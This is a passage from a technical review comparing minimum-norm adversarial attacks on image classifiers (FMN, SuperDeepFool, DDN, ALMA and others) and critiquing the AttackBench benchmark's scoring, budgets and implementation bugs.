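FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm) reuses DDN's adjustable radius, and SuperDeepFool adds a correction step to DeepFool. In the L2 tests from the papers that introduced them, FMN is about as strong as DDN, while SuperDeepFool usually finds slightly shorter perturbations than any of the four attacks and needs fewer gradient computations. Some of the older attacks do much worse in these tests than they did in earlier ones, so part of the newer attacks' advantage is doubtful.

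### How FMN sets the radius

Pintor and colleagues usually start FMN at the original image, with a radius of zero. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
2. Update the radius. Until the attack finds its first adversarial example, the radius is the current perturbation's length plus margin ÷ length of the gradient. After that, shrink the radius by a fraction γ if the network misclassifies the current image and enlarge it by γ if not. After a success, the radius also can't exceed the shortest successful perturbation so far.
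3. Take a step of length α in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the perturbation is now longer than the radius, shorten it to the radius.
4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

The ratio in step 2 is the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool and FAB use. FMN needs only one gradient for it, because it considers only the wrong class with the highest logit. On the toy problem, the first estimate is 2/5 = 0.4, the exact distance. DDN starts from a radius of 1 and takes 19 iterations to get close.

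FMN's printed algorithm counts a tie as a correct classification, so in exact arithmetic it would stay at 0.4 on the toy problem and never record a success. Exact ties are unlikely on a real network, but DeepFool avoids them by overshooting the boundary by 2%.

The fraction γ starts at 5% or 30% and falls to 0.01% by the last iteration, so the radius settles instead of moving back and forth by 5% as in DDN.

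The same scheme works for another norm if step 2 divides the margin by a different measure of the gradient and step 3 uses that norm's projection. For L-infinity, the measure is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which gives 2/(3 + 4) = 0.286 on the toy problem. Changing both pixels by that amount reaches the boundary.

FMN can also start from an image of another class. It then takes ten binary search steps along the line to the original image to get close to the boundary before the main search begins.

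### FMN's own L2 tests

Pintor and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on each of seven networks, only one of which was trained in the standard way. They allowed 1,000 forward passes per run and tuned every attack in two ways. First, they chose the best setting for the whole dataset. Second, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest perturbation. Each cell in the table gives the median for one setting per dataset, then the median for the best run per image.

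| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, regularly trained | 1.63 / 1.49 | 1.47 / 1.46 | 1.54 / 1.45 | 1.61 / 1.41 |
| MNIST, Madry's, L-infinity-trained | 5.15 / 4.22 | 2.01 / 1.71 | 1.59 / 1.36 | 1.42 / 1.23 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 3.71 / 2.78 | 2.62 / 2.56 | 2.81 / 2.62 | 2.61 / 2.50 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | undefined | 1.15 / 0.79 | 16.30 / 2.97 | 1.56 / 0.94 |
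| CIFAR-10, Madry's, L-infinity-trained | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained with extra data | 1.00 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 1.11 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 1.06 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

With one setting per dataset, DDN and FMN each win on three of the seven networks and tie on the other. With the best run for each image, FMN wins on five. Someone who runs an attack once per image therefore has little reason to replace DDN with FMN for the L2 norm. Pintor and colleagues claim only comparable performance in L2.

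FMN's clearest success is on Madry's MNIST network, where its median perturbation with one setting is 29% shorter than DDN's. Starting from an image of another class may have helped, because it avoids the flat region around the original. DDN does much better than FMN on CROWN-IBP, which is apparently the same network as in the previous section. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions hinder FMN's first steps there.

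FMN is no faster than DDN either. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, each forward pass and its associated computation took 24.1 milliseconds for DDN, 24.9 for FMN, 25.9 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 84.3 for FAB. DDN also came within 10% of its final median in fewer passes than FMN on five of the seven networks. However, this second measure uses each attack's own final result as the target, so a weak attack can also look fast.

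On ImageNet, Pintor and colleagues compared FMN only with PGD, which is not a minimum-norm attack, using two pretrained networks. At a perturbation length of 0.15, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 65.8% of images, compared with 61.7% for PGD.

### How strong the baselines were

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues had already run DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack on four of these networks, or close copies of them. Here are their medians next to those from the FMN paper with one setting per dataset:

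| Network | Carlini and Wagner, DDN paper | Carlini and Wagner, FMN paper | DDN, DDN paper | DDN, FMN paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry's | 2.11 | 5.15 | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| MNIST, DDN-trained | 2.61 | 3.71 | 2.58 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10, Madry's | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

DDN's medians are 2% to 12% larger in the FMN paper, which different images or slightly different networks could explain. Carlini and Wagner's are 19% to 144% larger, probably mainly because the attack was limited to 1,000 forward passes. Each search step can take up to 250 iterations, so that limit allows about four of the usual nine steps. The comparison is fair at that limit, but it can't show that FMN beats the full attack.

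### SuperDeepFool

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, without checking whether the perturbation is parallel to the margin's gradient, as it would be at the closest boundary point. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they are parallel. For DeepFool's perturbations on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the cosine averaged 0.14.

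Their attack repeats two steps:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the prediction changes.
2. Compute the gradient at the misclassified point, for the boundary between the true class and the new one. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along this gradient.

The second step turns the perturbation towards the right direction and shortens it, usually enough to bring the image back to the correct side of the boundary. DeepFool then restarts from there. The attack stops when the shortened perturbation still fools the network. A final search looks for the boundary along the straight line back to the original image.

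The curved example from the FAB section shows why this helps. Its margin is 1 − 2a − 4ab, and the shortest perturbation has length 0.409. Without DeepFool's extra 2%, and counting a tie as an error, the attack goes like this:

| Step | Perturbation | Length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0 |
| Correction | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | (0.325, 0.275) | 0.426 | −0.008 |
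| Correction | (0.374, 0.157) | 0.406 | 0.016 |
| DeepFool | (0.379, 0.160) | 0.411 | just below 0 |

The first correction turns the perturbation too far, and the second turns it part of the way back. After three rounds of DeepFool the perturbation is 0.5% too long, whereas FAB's is 1.4% too long after ten iterations. FAB turns more slowly because it gives the pull towards the original image at most a tenth of the weight. Turning more slowly may help on networks whose gradients change more abruptly than in this example.

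Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also varied how often they corrected. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median was 0.15. The median fell to 0.13 with a correction after every DeepFool step, to 0.11 with one after every third step, and to 0.10 with correction only after DeepFool had crossed the boundary. Three corrections after every DeepFool step gave 0.14, possibly because repeated corrections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

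### SuperDeepFool on regularly trained networks

In these tests, DDN, FAB, ALMA and FMN had budgets of 100 and 1,000 iterations, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report each attack's better result. The last column gives the average number of gradients that SuperDeepFool used per image.

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB | ALMA | FMN | SuperDeepFool | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
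| MNIST, small network | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 37 |

SuperDeepFool is best or tied for best on every network. It also had or tied for the shortest median on six other CIFAR-10 networks with different pooling layers. The differences are often only 0.01, the smallest that the rounding can show. The table's ALMA result on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet uses 100 gradients. Rony, Granger and colleagues measured 0.09 for ALMA with 1,000 iterations on what may be the same network.

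SuperDeepFool's reduction in computation is more convincing. On the Wide ResNet, it used 25 gradients, ALMA used 100 and Carlini and Wagner's attack used 90,000. The counts for FAB are inconsistent, with ten gradients per iteration on MNIST and apparently one on this CIFAR-10 network. Running times don't depend on these counts. On the same hardware, SuperDeepFool took 0.48 seconds, FMN 1.42, DDN 1.54, ALMA 1.71, FAB 2.33 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 735.

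### SuperDeepFool on adversarially trained networks

| Network | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FAB | ALMA | FMN | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, DDN-trained | not tested | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet, L2-trained | 1.17 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
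| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | undefined | 1.46 | 3.34 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.37 |

SuperDeepFool used 46 gradients on the ResNet-18, 49 on ImageNet and 52 on CROWN-IBP. It leads on three of the five networks, and ALMA on the other two. Its lead over FAB on ImageNet is negligible, because a gap of 0.01 in the median corresponds to about one image in 1,000 at the rate estimated earlier for such a network.

SuperDeepFool's final line search also matters. Without it, the attack's median perturbation norm on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 1.09, compared with 1.04 to 1.08 for DDN, ALMA, FAB and FMN. With it, the median fell to 1.04, the same as DDN's. Adding a line search to DDN and ALMA hardly changed their results.

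The SuperDeepFool paper's ImageNet medians for Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN and FAB equal those of Rony, Granger and colleagues to two decimals, so the tests probably used the same code and networks. The paper lists DDN's median on CROWN-IBP as 1.46 with 1,000 iterations, which looks like a mistake, because Rony, Granger and colleagues measured 1.46 with 100 iterations and 0.97 with 1,000. If 0.97 is right, SuperDeepFool's median on CROWN-IBP is 41% larger than DDN's, although DDN fails on 0.7% of images.

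FMN's 1.43 on the DDN-trained network is also suspicious. It is almost twice DDN's median, whereas Pintor and colleagues found a median of 0.91 for both attacks on that network. The SuperDeepFool paper reports 1.10 for FMN in another test. Poor settings or a fault in the implementation are more likely causes than too few iterations, since FMN needed only seven forward passes to come within 10% of its final median in Pintor and colleagues' test.

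Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool in AutoAttack. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, at a perturbation length of 0.5, this reduced the number of gradients by 23% to 65%. Accuracy under attack stayed within about a point on four networks and fell by about four points on the other two. The four-point drops are hard to reconcile with their remark that the two attacks fool nearly the same images.

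SuperDeepFool has no setting for its budget, so a user with more time can't simply increase the number of iterations, as with ALMA. Stopping it early may leave the user without an adversarial example. Its targeted version failed on 1.8% of images on a regularly trained network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues warn that misleading gradients can defeat it, as they can other gradient-based attacks.

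### What tuning can change

FMN's weak results in other people's tests may partly reflect its settings. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) and its successor *HO-FMN* (2024) describe a version of FMN that keeps the rule for the radius but makes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule adjustable. The best combination for each network is chosen automatically by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to select the next one. Tuning made FMN competitive with existing attacks, but the experiments in *HO-FMN* cover only the L-infinity norm.

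The size of that improvement may not carry over to L2, but default settings can make an attack look weaker than it is there too. In Pintor and colleagues' L2 results on the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data, keeping the best run for each image shortened FAB's median perturbation by 35%, Carlini and Wagner's by 26%, FMN's by 7% and DDN's by 5%. Some of this comes from running each attack many times, so tuning alone would gain less. Still, a comparison that uses one setting for every image favours DDN.

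### Which attacks a mixed ensemble needs

Scionis and colleagues asked which combination of attacks gives the best robust accuracy curve for a limited number of queries. Their L2 candidates were ALMA, DDN, FMN, two primal-dual attacks and APGD_min. Primal-dual attacks update a multiplier alongside the perturbation, as ALMA does. APGD_min, the single-run version of APGD, takes its first radius from a linear estimate, as FMN does.

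A greedy procedure built the ensembles on 17 networks. At each stage, it gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average result most per extra query. With totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, it always gave ALMA a full run of 1,000. The rest went to APGD_min and the primal-dual attack PDGD, and at 12,000 also to extra targeted runs of ALMA. It never chose DDN or FMN.

This is good evidence that ALMA is useful in a mixed ensemble, and it doesn't come from ALMA's authors. On 13 other networks, at the L2 perturbation limit usually used for each dataset, the largest ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack.

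The result is weaker evidence of how strong DDN and FMN are on their own, because an attack can be nearly as good as ALMA and still add nothing if it succeeds on the same images. APGD_min may already succeed on the images FMN would add. Almost all the attacks ran with default settings. All 30 networks were built to be robust, so the ensembles may not suit regularly trained ones. Scionis and colleagues also left Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB and SuperDeepFool out of the pool.

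## A benchmark that gives every attack the same number of queries

AttackBench runs every attack on the same networks and images, and stops each one after 2,000 queries per image. In its L2 ranking, DDN comes first on ImageNet and ties for first with APGD on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB and ALMA all rank outside the top five. However, DDN's tie on CIFAR-10 depends on a single network, and the query limit weakens Carlini and Wagner's attack and FAB far more than it weakens DDN.

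### Networks and queries

Cinà and colleagues collected 20 attacks in 102 implementations, 42 of them for the L2 norm. The code comes from the attacks' own authors and from six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, TorchAttacks, DeepRobust and Rony's Adversarial Library. The images are the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 and a random 5,000 from ImageNet. There are nine networks:

| Label | Dataset | Network |
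|---|---|---|
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, regularly trained |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | Trained with CROWN-IBP |
| C3 | CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained to be less confident on attacked images |
| C4 | CIFAR-10 | Uses an activation function that obscures gradients |
| C5 | CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained with extra data |
| I1 | ImageNet | ResNet-50, regularly trained |
| I2 | ImageNet | Adversarially trained with a fast method |
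| I3 | ImageNet | Adversarially trained |
| I4 | ImageNet | Vision transformer, adversarially trained |

Cinà and colleagues included C4 to test how attacks perform under gradient masking. None of the robust networks appears to be L2-trained, so the benchmark can't test the attacks on the kind of network that L2 robustness research mostly focuses on.

A wrapper around each network counts the forward and backward passes for every image. Once an attack has used 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient for every further request, so the attack keeps running without an error but gets no new information. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run. Some libraries return the last image tried instead of the best one, so anyone using them directly may get worse results than the benchmark reports.

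For DDN, ALMA and FMN, 2,000 queries means 1,000 iterations. Almost all attacks keep their default settings. For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, the benchmark searches over ε. It starts at ε = 1 and doubles ε after a failure or halves it after a success until the outcome changes, then does a binary search between the last two values. The search has ten steps, with about 100 iterations each.

### Local and global optimality

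The benchmark scores an attack by its whole robust accuracy curve instead of one point on it. Let ρ be the network's accuracy on unmodified images and A the area under the curve from 0 to some length ε₀. For comparison, Cinà and colleagues combine all the attacks they tested, keeping the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. Call the area under that curve A*, and let ε₀ be the length at which it reaches zero. Then

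local optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

The product ρε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, because accuracy would stay at ρ all the way to ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best known result on every image scores 1. (The AAAI version of the formula prints the accuracy at ε₀ in place of ρ, but the text around it makes clear that ρ is meant.)

Suppose two attacks and five images make up the whole benchmark, and the network already misclassifies the first image:

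| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Here ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 1.0, so ρε₀ is 0.8. The area under a curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. This area is 0.46 for attack A, 0.50 for attack B and 0.44 for the best known results. Attack A therefore scores (0.8 − 0.46)/(0.8 − 0.44) = 0.34/0.36, or 94%, and attack B scores (0.8 − 0.50)/(0.8 − 0.44) = 0.30/0.36, or 83%.

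The median would reverse their ranking, at 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, because it depends only on image 3. The new measure uses more of the data but still misses some errors. Attack A's perturbation for image 5 is 40% too long, but this doesn't affect its score because the area stops at ε₀. The score would be the same if A had failed on that image completely.

The scores also depend heavily on the hardest image. If image 5 needed a perturbation of length 3.0 and both attacks found it, ε₀ would be 3.0 and the scores would rise to 99% and 96%, even with the same results on the other four images. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that perturbations are 2% too long, and scores on different networks or datasets are hard to compare.

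Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over a dataset's networks. If attack A scored 94% on one network and 60% on another, its global optimality would be 77%.

### The L2 rankings

These are the five best L2 attacks on each dataset, each in its best implementation. BIM is an early form of PGD.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Global optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
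|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 100% | 92.9% | 998 | 998 | 278 |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD | 100% | 92.9% | 775 | 755 | 709 |
| CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD | 100% | 92.2% | 522 | 482 | 642 |
| CIFAR-10 | PDGD | 99% | 91.7% | 994 | 994 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10 | FMN | 99.5% | 90.8% | 998 | 998 | 275 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 100% | 98.6% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 336 |
| ImageNet | Targeted APGD | 99.9% | 98.1% | 670 | 650 | 325 |
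| ImageNet | BIM | 100% | 97.3% | 1,000 | 990 | 1,252 |
| ImageNet | FMN | 99.6% | 97.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 363 |
| ImageNet | APGD | 100% | 95.9% | 1,000 | 990 | 334 |

The times are probably for one batch of images on each attack's slowest network. On CIFAR-10, APGD took two and a half times as long as DDN even though it used fewer passes, probably because most code for fixed-budget attacks accepts only one ε per batch, while the search requires a different ε for each image. Adversarial Library is the only one of the six libraries that accepts a separate ε for each image, and its targeted APGD was as fast as DDN on ImageNet.

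Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB and ALMA are also missing from the bottom five on CIFAR-10. The highest score in that group is 40.6%, for Foolbox's DeepFool, so the three attacks' global scores lie between 40.6% and 90.8%. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues ran only nine L2 implementations, leaving out some that had done badly on CIFAR-10, so an attack missing from the ImageNet top five may not have been tested.

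### One network decides first place

On C2, the CROWN-IBP network, the nine best L2 results Cinà and colleagues measured were:

| Attack and source | Success rate | Local optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 100% | 88.7% | 999 | 999 | 3.7 |
| DDN-NQ, Adversarial Library | 100% | 88.7% | 999 | 999 | 3.6 |
| DDN, Adversarial Library | 99.3% | 87.2% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
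| FAB, TorchAttacks | 92.2% | 86.8% | 128 | 635 | 3.2 |
| FAB, Adversarial Library | 99.0% | 86.1% | 360 | 1,618 | 3.6 |
| FMN, Adversarial Library | 98.1% | 85.2% | 998 | 998 | 3.4 |
| FAB, original | 98.2% | 84.1% | 128 | 635 | 2.9 |
| ALMA, Adversarial Library | 100% | 82.8% | 993 | 993 | 5.6 |
| PDGD, Adversarial Library | 95.0% | 82.3% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 |

Neither form of APGD is on this list, so each scored at most 82.3% on C2. To reach its global score of 92.9%, APGD must have averaged at least about 95.5% on the other four networks. By the same arithmetic, targeted APGD averaged at least 94.7% and DDN about 94%. Without C2, APGD would be first on CIFAR-10 and DDN would be third at best. I wouldn't call either ordering the right one, because there is good reason to discount C2 when testing ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it may matter most when testing an unfamiliar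 defence.

The success rates on C2 are inflated because they count the images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which are about 61% of the total. PDGD succeeded on 95% of all images, but failed on roughly one in eight of those it had to attack. TorchAttacks' version of FAB failed on one in five, while ALMA and the two best versions of DDN failed on none.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is not among the nine either, so its best score on C2 is also 82.3% or lower.

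### Agreement with the earlier tests

With a small budget, DDN beats Carlini and Wagner's attack, as it did in every earlier comparison that limited both attacks' budgets. DeepFool again does poorly on CIFAR-10. On C2, DDN leads ALMA, as it did by median distance on the CROWN-IBP network for MNIST. FAB did terribly on that MNIST network but comes close to DDN on C2, so its failure on the MNIST network was not due to a general weakness against CROWN-IBP training.

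ALMA's result is harder to reconcile with the earlier findings. In Rony, Granger and colleagues' test, ALMA's median perturbation was smaller than DDN's on all six CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with the same 1,000 iterations that both attacks get in AttackBench. On both datasets in AttackBench, DDN ranks first and ALMA is outside the top five.

Rounding to 8-bit values probably explains part of the reversal. "NQ" in the table apparently stands for "no quantisation", so this version of DDN skips the rounding. On C2, skipping it raised DDN's score by 1.5 points and its success rate to 100%. The success rate and pass count in the CIFAR-10 ranking also fit the unrounded versions better. If Rony, Granger and colleagues left rounding on, they tested a weaker DDN than the one that leads here.

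The choice of networks probably matters more. ALMA's 82.8% on C2 is low, but it can't be the whole reason for ALMA's absence from the top five. ALMA must also have averaged less than about 92.8% on the other four CIFAR-10 networks, where DDN averaged 94%. The L1 results suggest where it might have lost ground:

| Network | ALMA, L1 | FMN, L1 | PDPGD, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 97% | 97% | 96% |
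| C2 | 55% | 75% | 91% |
| C3 | 87% | 94% | 93% |
| C4 | 17% | 91% | 90% |
| C5 | 96% | 95% | 97% |

In L1, ALMA is as good as any attack on the regularly trained network and nearly as good on C5, but it does very badly on C4. It found an adversarial example for every image there, so its poor result must mean that most of these examples were far from the original images. PDPGD, a relative of PDGD, has no similar drop. If something similar but milder happened to ALMA in L2, it could still be the better choice on the networks where Rony, Granger and colleagues tested it. I think this is the most likely explanation, though L1 and L2 attacks can behave quite differently on the same network.

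In the earlier test, the median on an adversarially trained ImageNet network depends on a small share of easy images, whereas the benchmark's optimality score uses all images up to ε₀. An attack that is excellent on easy images and mediocre on hard ones would do better in the earlier test than in the benchmark.

APGD does well in both tests. Its search over ε took roughly 1,500 queries per image in AttackBench, compared with about 12,000 forward passes on MNIST in the earlier test. So an attack designed for a fixed ε can produce good minimum-norm results without an enormous number of queries, at least on these networks.

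### What 2,000 queries leave for Carlini and Wagner's attack and FAB

Cinà and colleagues had to fit Carlini and Wagner's whole search into 2,000 queries, which allows 1,000 iterations in total. Spread evenly over the usual nine penalty weights, that is 111 iterations per weight, instead of up to 10,000. AttackBench therefore shows that the attack performs poorly with 2,000 queries, but it gives little evidence about the full version.

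ART's version makes the problem worse by computing the gradients of the two logits separately and subtracting one from the other, which takes two backward passes when one would do. Each iteration then uses one forward and two backward passes, so the limit allows 667 iterations instead of 1,000.

FAB has the same problem on a larger scale because it runs a backward pass for every class. Adversarial Library's version used 1,618 backward passes per image on C2, or about 162 iterations with ten classes. FAB still beat ALMA there with a sixth of the iterations. The original code skips images that the network already misclassifies, which lowers its average counts, so the smaller counts don't mean it had queries left over. FAB may also lose its final search along the line back to the original image, because that search comes after the last iteration, when the wrapper may already have stopped returning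 real results.

On ImageNet, one iteration of the standard form of FAB needs about 1,000 backward passes, so the limit allows only one complete iteration. The targeted variant, at 100 iterations per class, would cover about six of its usual nine target classes. The limit therefore almost guaranteed FAB's absence from the ImageNet top five. Counting queries is fair in that an inefficient attack should score worse. But on CIFAR-10, code that computed all the class gradients in one backward pass would run several times as many iterations within the same limit.

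### The same attack in different libraries

For some attacks, the choice of library matters more than the choice of attack. ART's version of APGD scored 26% in the L1 test on CIFAR-10, while the original scored 90.9%. By default, ART runs the attack from five random starting points, while the original uses one, so ART's version uses up its queries on the first few values of ε before it can try smaller ones.

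APGD's L2 results also vary between implementations. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues report 95.9% for Adversarial Library's version and 36.2% for the original, and note that the original uses cross-entropy while the library uses the logit ratio. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain the 60-point gap, since DDN also uses cross-entropy and ranked first. The ranking also lists the two versions together as giving similar results, so either that listing or the 36.2% figure must be wrong.

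Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack shows a smaller gap. On C1, Adversarial Library's version scored 61% in 207 seconds and ART's scored 42% in 2,270 seconds. On C5 the scores were 95% and 81%. DDN's scores vary much less between versions, and on C2 all three are within 1.5 points of each other.

Cinà and colleagues also list five faults in the code they tested:

- The original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack crashes unless its starting points are all misclassified.
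- DeepFool in TorchAttacks can fail on a batch of images because a class label goes out of range.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in the L1 norm, because the code has no case for it.
- JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels, has no untargeted form in ART.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes in its L0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels.

None of these affects an L2 version of the four attacks. The fourth is more a missing feature than a bug.

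### Broken code with good scores

The fault in TorchAttacks' FAB reveals a problem with the benchmark's scores. In the L1 test, this version never made a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Its success rate on C1, for example, is 5%, which is the network's ordinary error rate. By the formula, it should score 0, but its published scores are between 54% and 61% on all five networks. On C4, the broken version scores 54%, while the original code, which succeeded on 92% of images, scores 10%.

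Something similar happens in the L-infinity test, where TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on C1 and still scored 66%. So the code that computes the scores apparently doesn't always treat failures as the formula does. DDN, APGD and ALMA succeed on every image, so their scores should be unaffected. But this mismatch could explain why TorchAttacks' FAB scores higher than the original code in the C2 table, despite a lower success rate and the same number of passes. I would put little weight on the order of the three FAB versions.

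The paper also has smaller errors. The L1 ranking for CIFAR-10 puts the EAD attack fifth but lists ALMA's pass counts and run time beside it. The paper also gives the number of configurations as 815, while its breakdown adds up to 650. None of this changes the L2 ranking, but gaps of a point or two mean little. For example, PDPGD's score in the L-infinity test rose from 90.8% to 94.6% when it attacked one image at a time instead of 128.

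### The best known result is not the minimum

A score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the collection did better. If every attack misses the same nearby adversarial example, all their scores are too high. If the true minimum distances in the five-image example were 10% shorter than the best known ones, attack A would score 86% instead of 94%, and attack B 74% instead of 83%.

This error is likely to be largest on networks like C4, where misleading gradients affect many attacks at once and the collection contains only gradient-based attacks. It is also hardest to check there, because exact solvers can't handle networks of that size.

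The lower bound from a robustness proof is also too loose to help much. If one of CROWN-IBP's L-infinity proofs rules out errors when each pixel changes by up to 8/255, any successful perturbation must change at least one pixel by more than that, which puts its L2 length above 0.031. In the earlier tests, attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks typically needed lengths of 0.6 to 1. Such a proof would therefore leave a wide range in which the true minimum could lie almost anywhere.

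Scores can also fall as the benchmark grows. Anyone can submit the distances from a new attack, and the reference improves wherever that attack found a shorter perturbation. If a third attack found a perturbation of length 0.1 for image 2, attack A's score would drop from 94% to 89% without anyone running it again. SuperDeepFool, which beat most of these attacks in its own paper's tests, is not among the 20.

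The published ranking has changed little so far. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) discuss the same 102 implementations and nine networks. They again name DDN and APGD among the few attacks that do consistently well, but they report no new L2 scores. On the project's website, Cinà, Rony and Pintor describe the same set of attacks.

### Defaults, one limit and the people who built it

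Default settings make the benchmark realistic, since most people use them, but they favour attacks whose defaults suit its query limit. Earlier papers had used DDN, ALMA and FMN with 1,000 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack was designed for many more queries and FAB for many restarts. The benchmark tests only one query limit, so it can't show how the ranking would change at 200 queries, where ALMA is probably weaker, or at 100,000, where Carlini and Wagner's attack would have enough queries for its search.

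The team also includes creators of DDN, ALMA and FMN, and the maintainer of Adversarial Library, whose code supplies many of the best results. That is a reason to want a replication, but it doesn't seem like a reason to dismiss the ranking, because ALMA does worse here than in its own paper and APGD, from a rival group, shares first place on CIFAR-10. The code and test images are public, so another group could rerun the L2 part with a second query limit and a few L2-trained networks. That would settle more than another new attack would.
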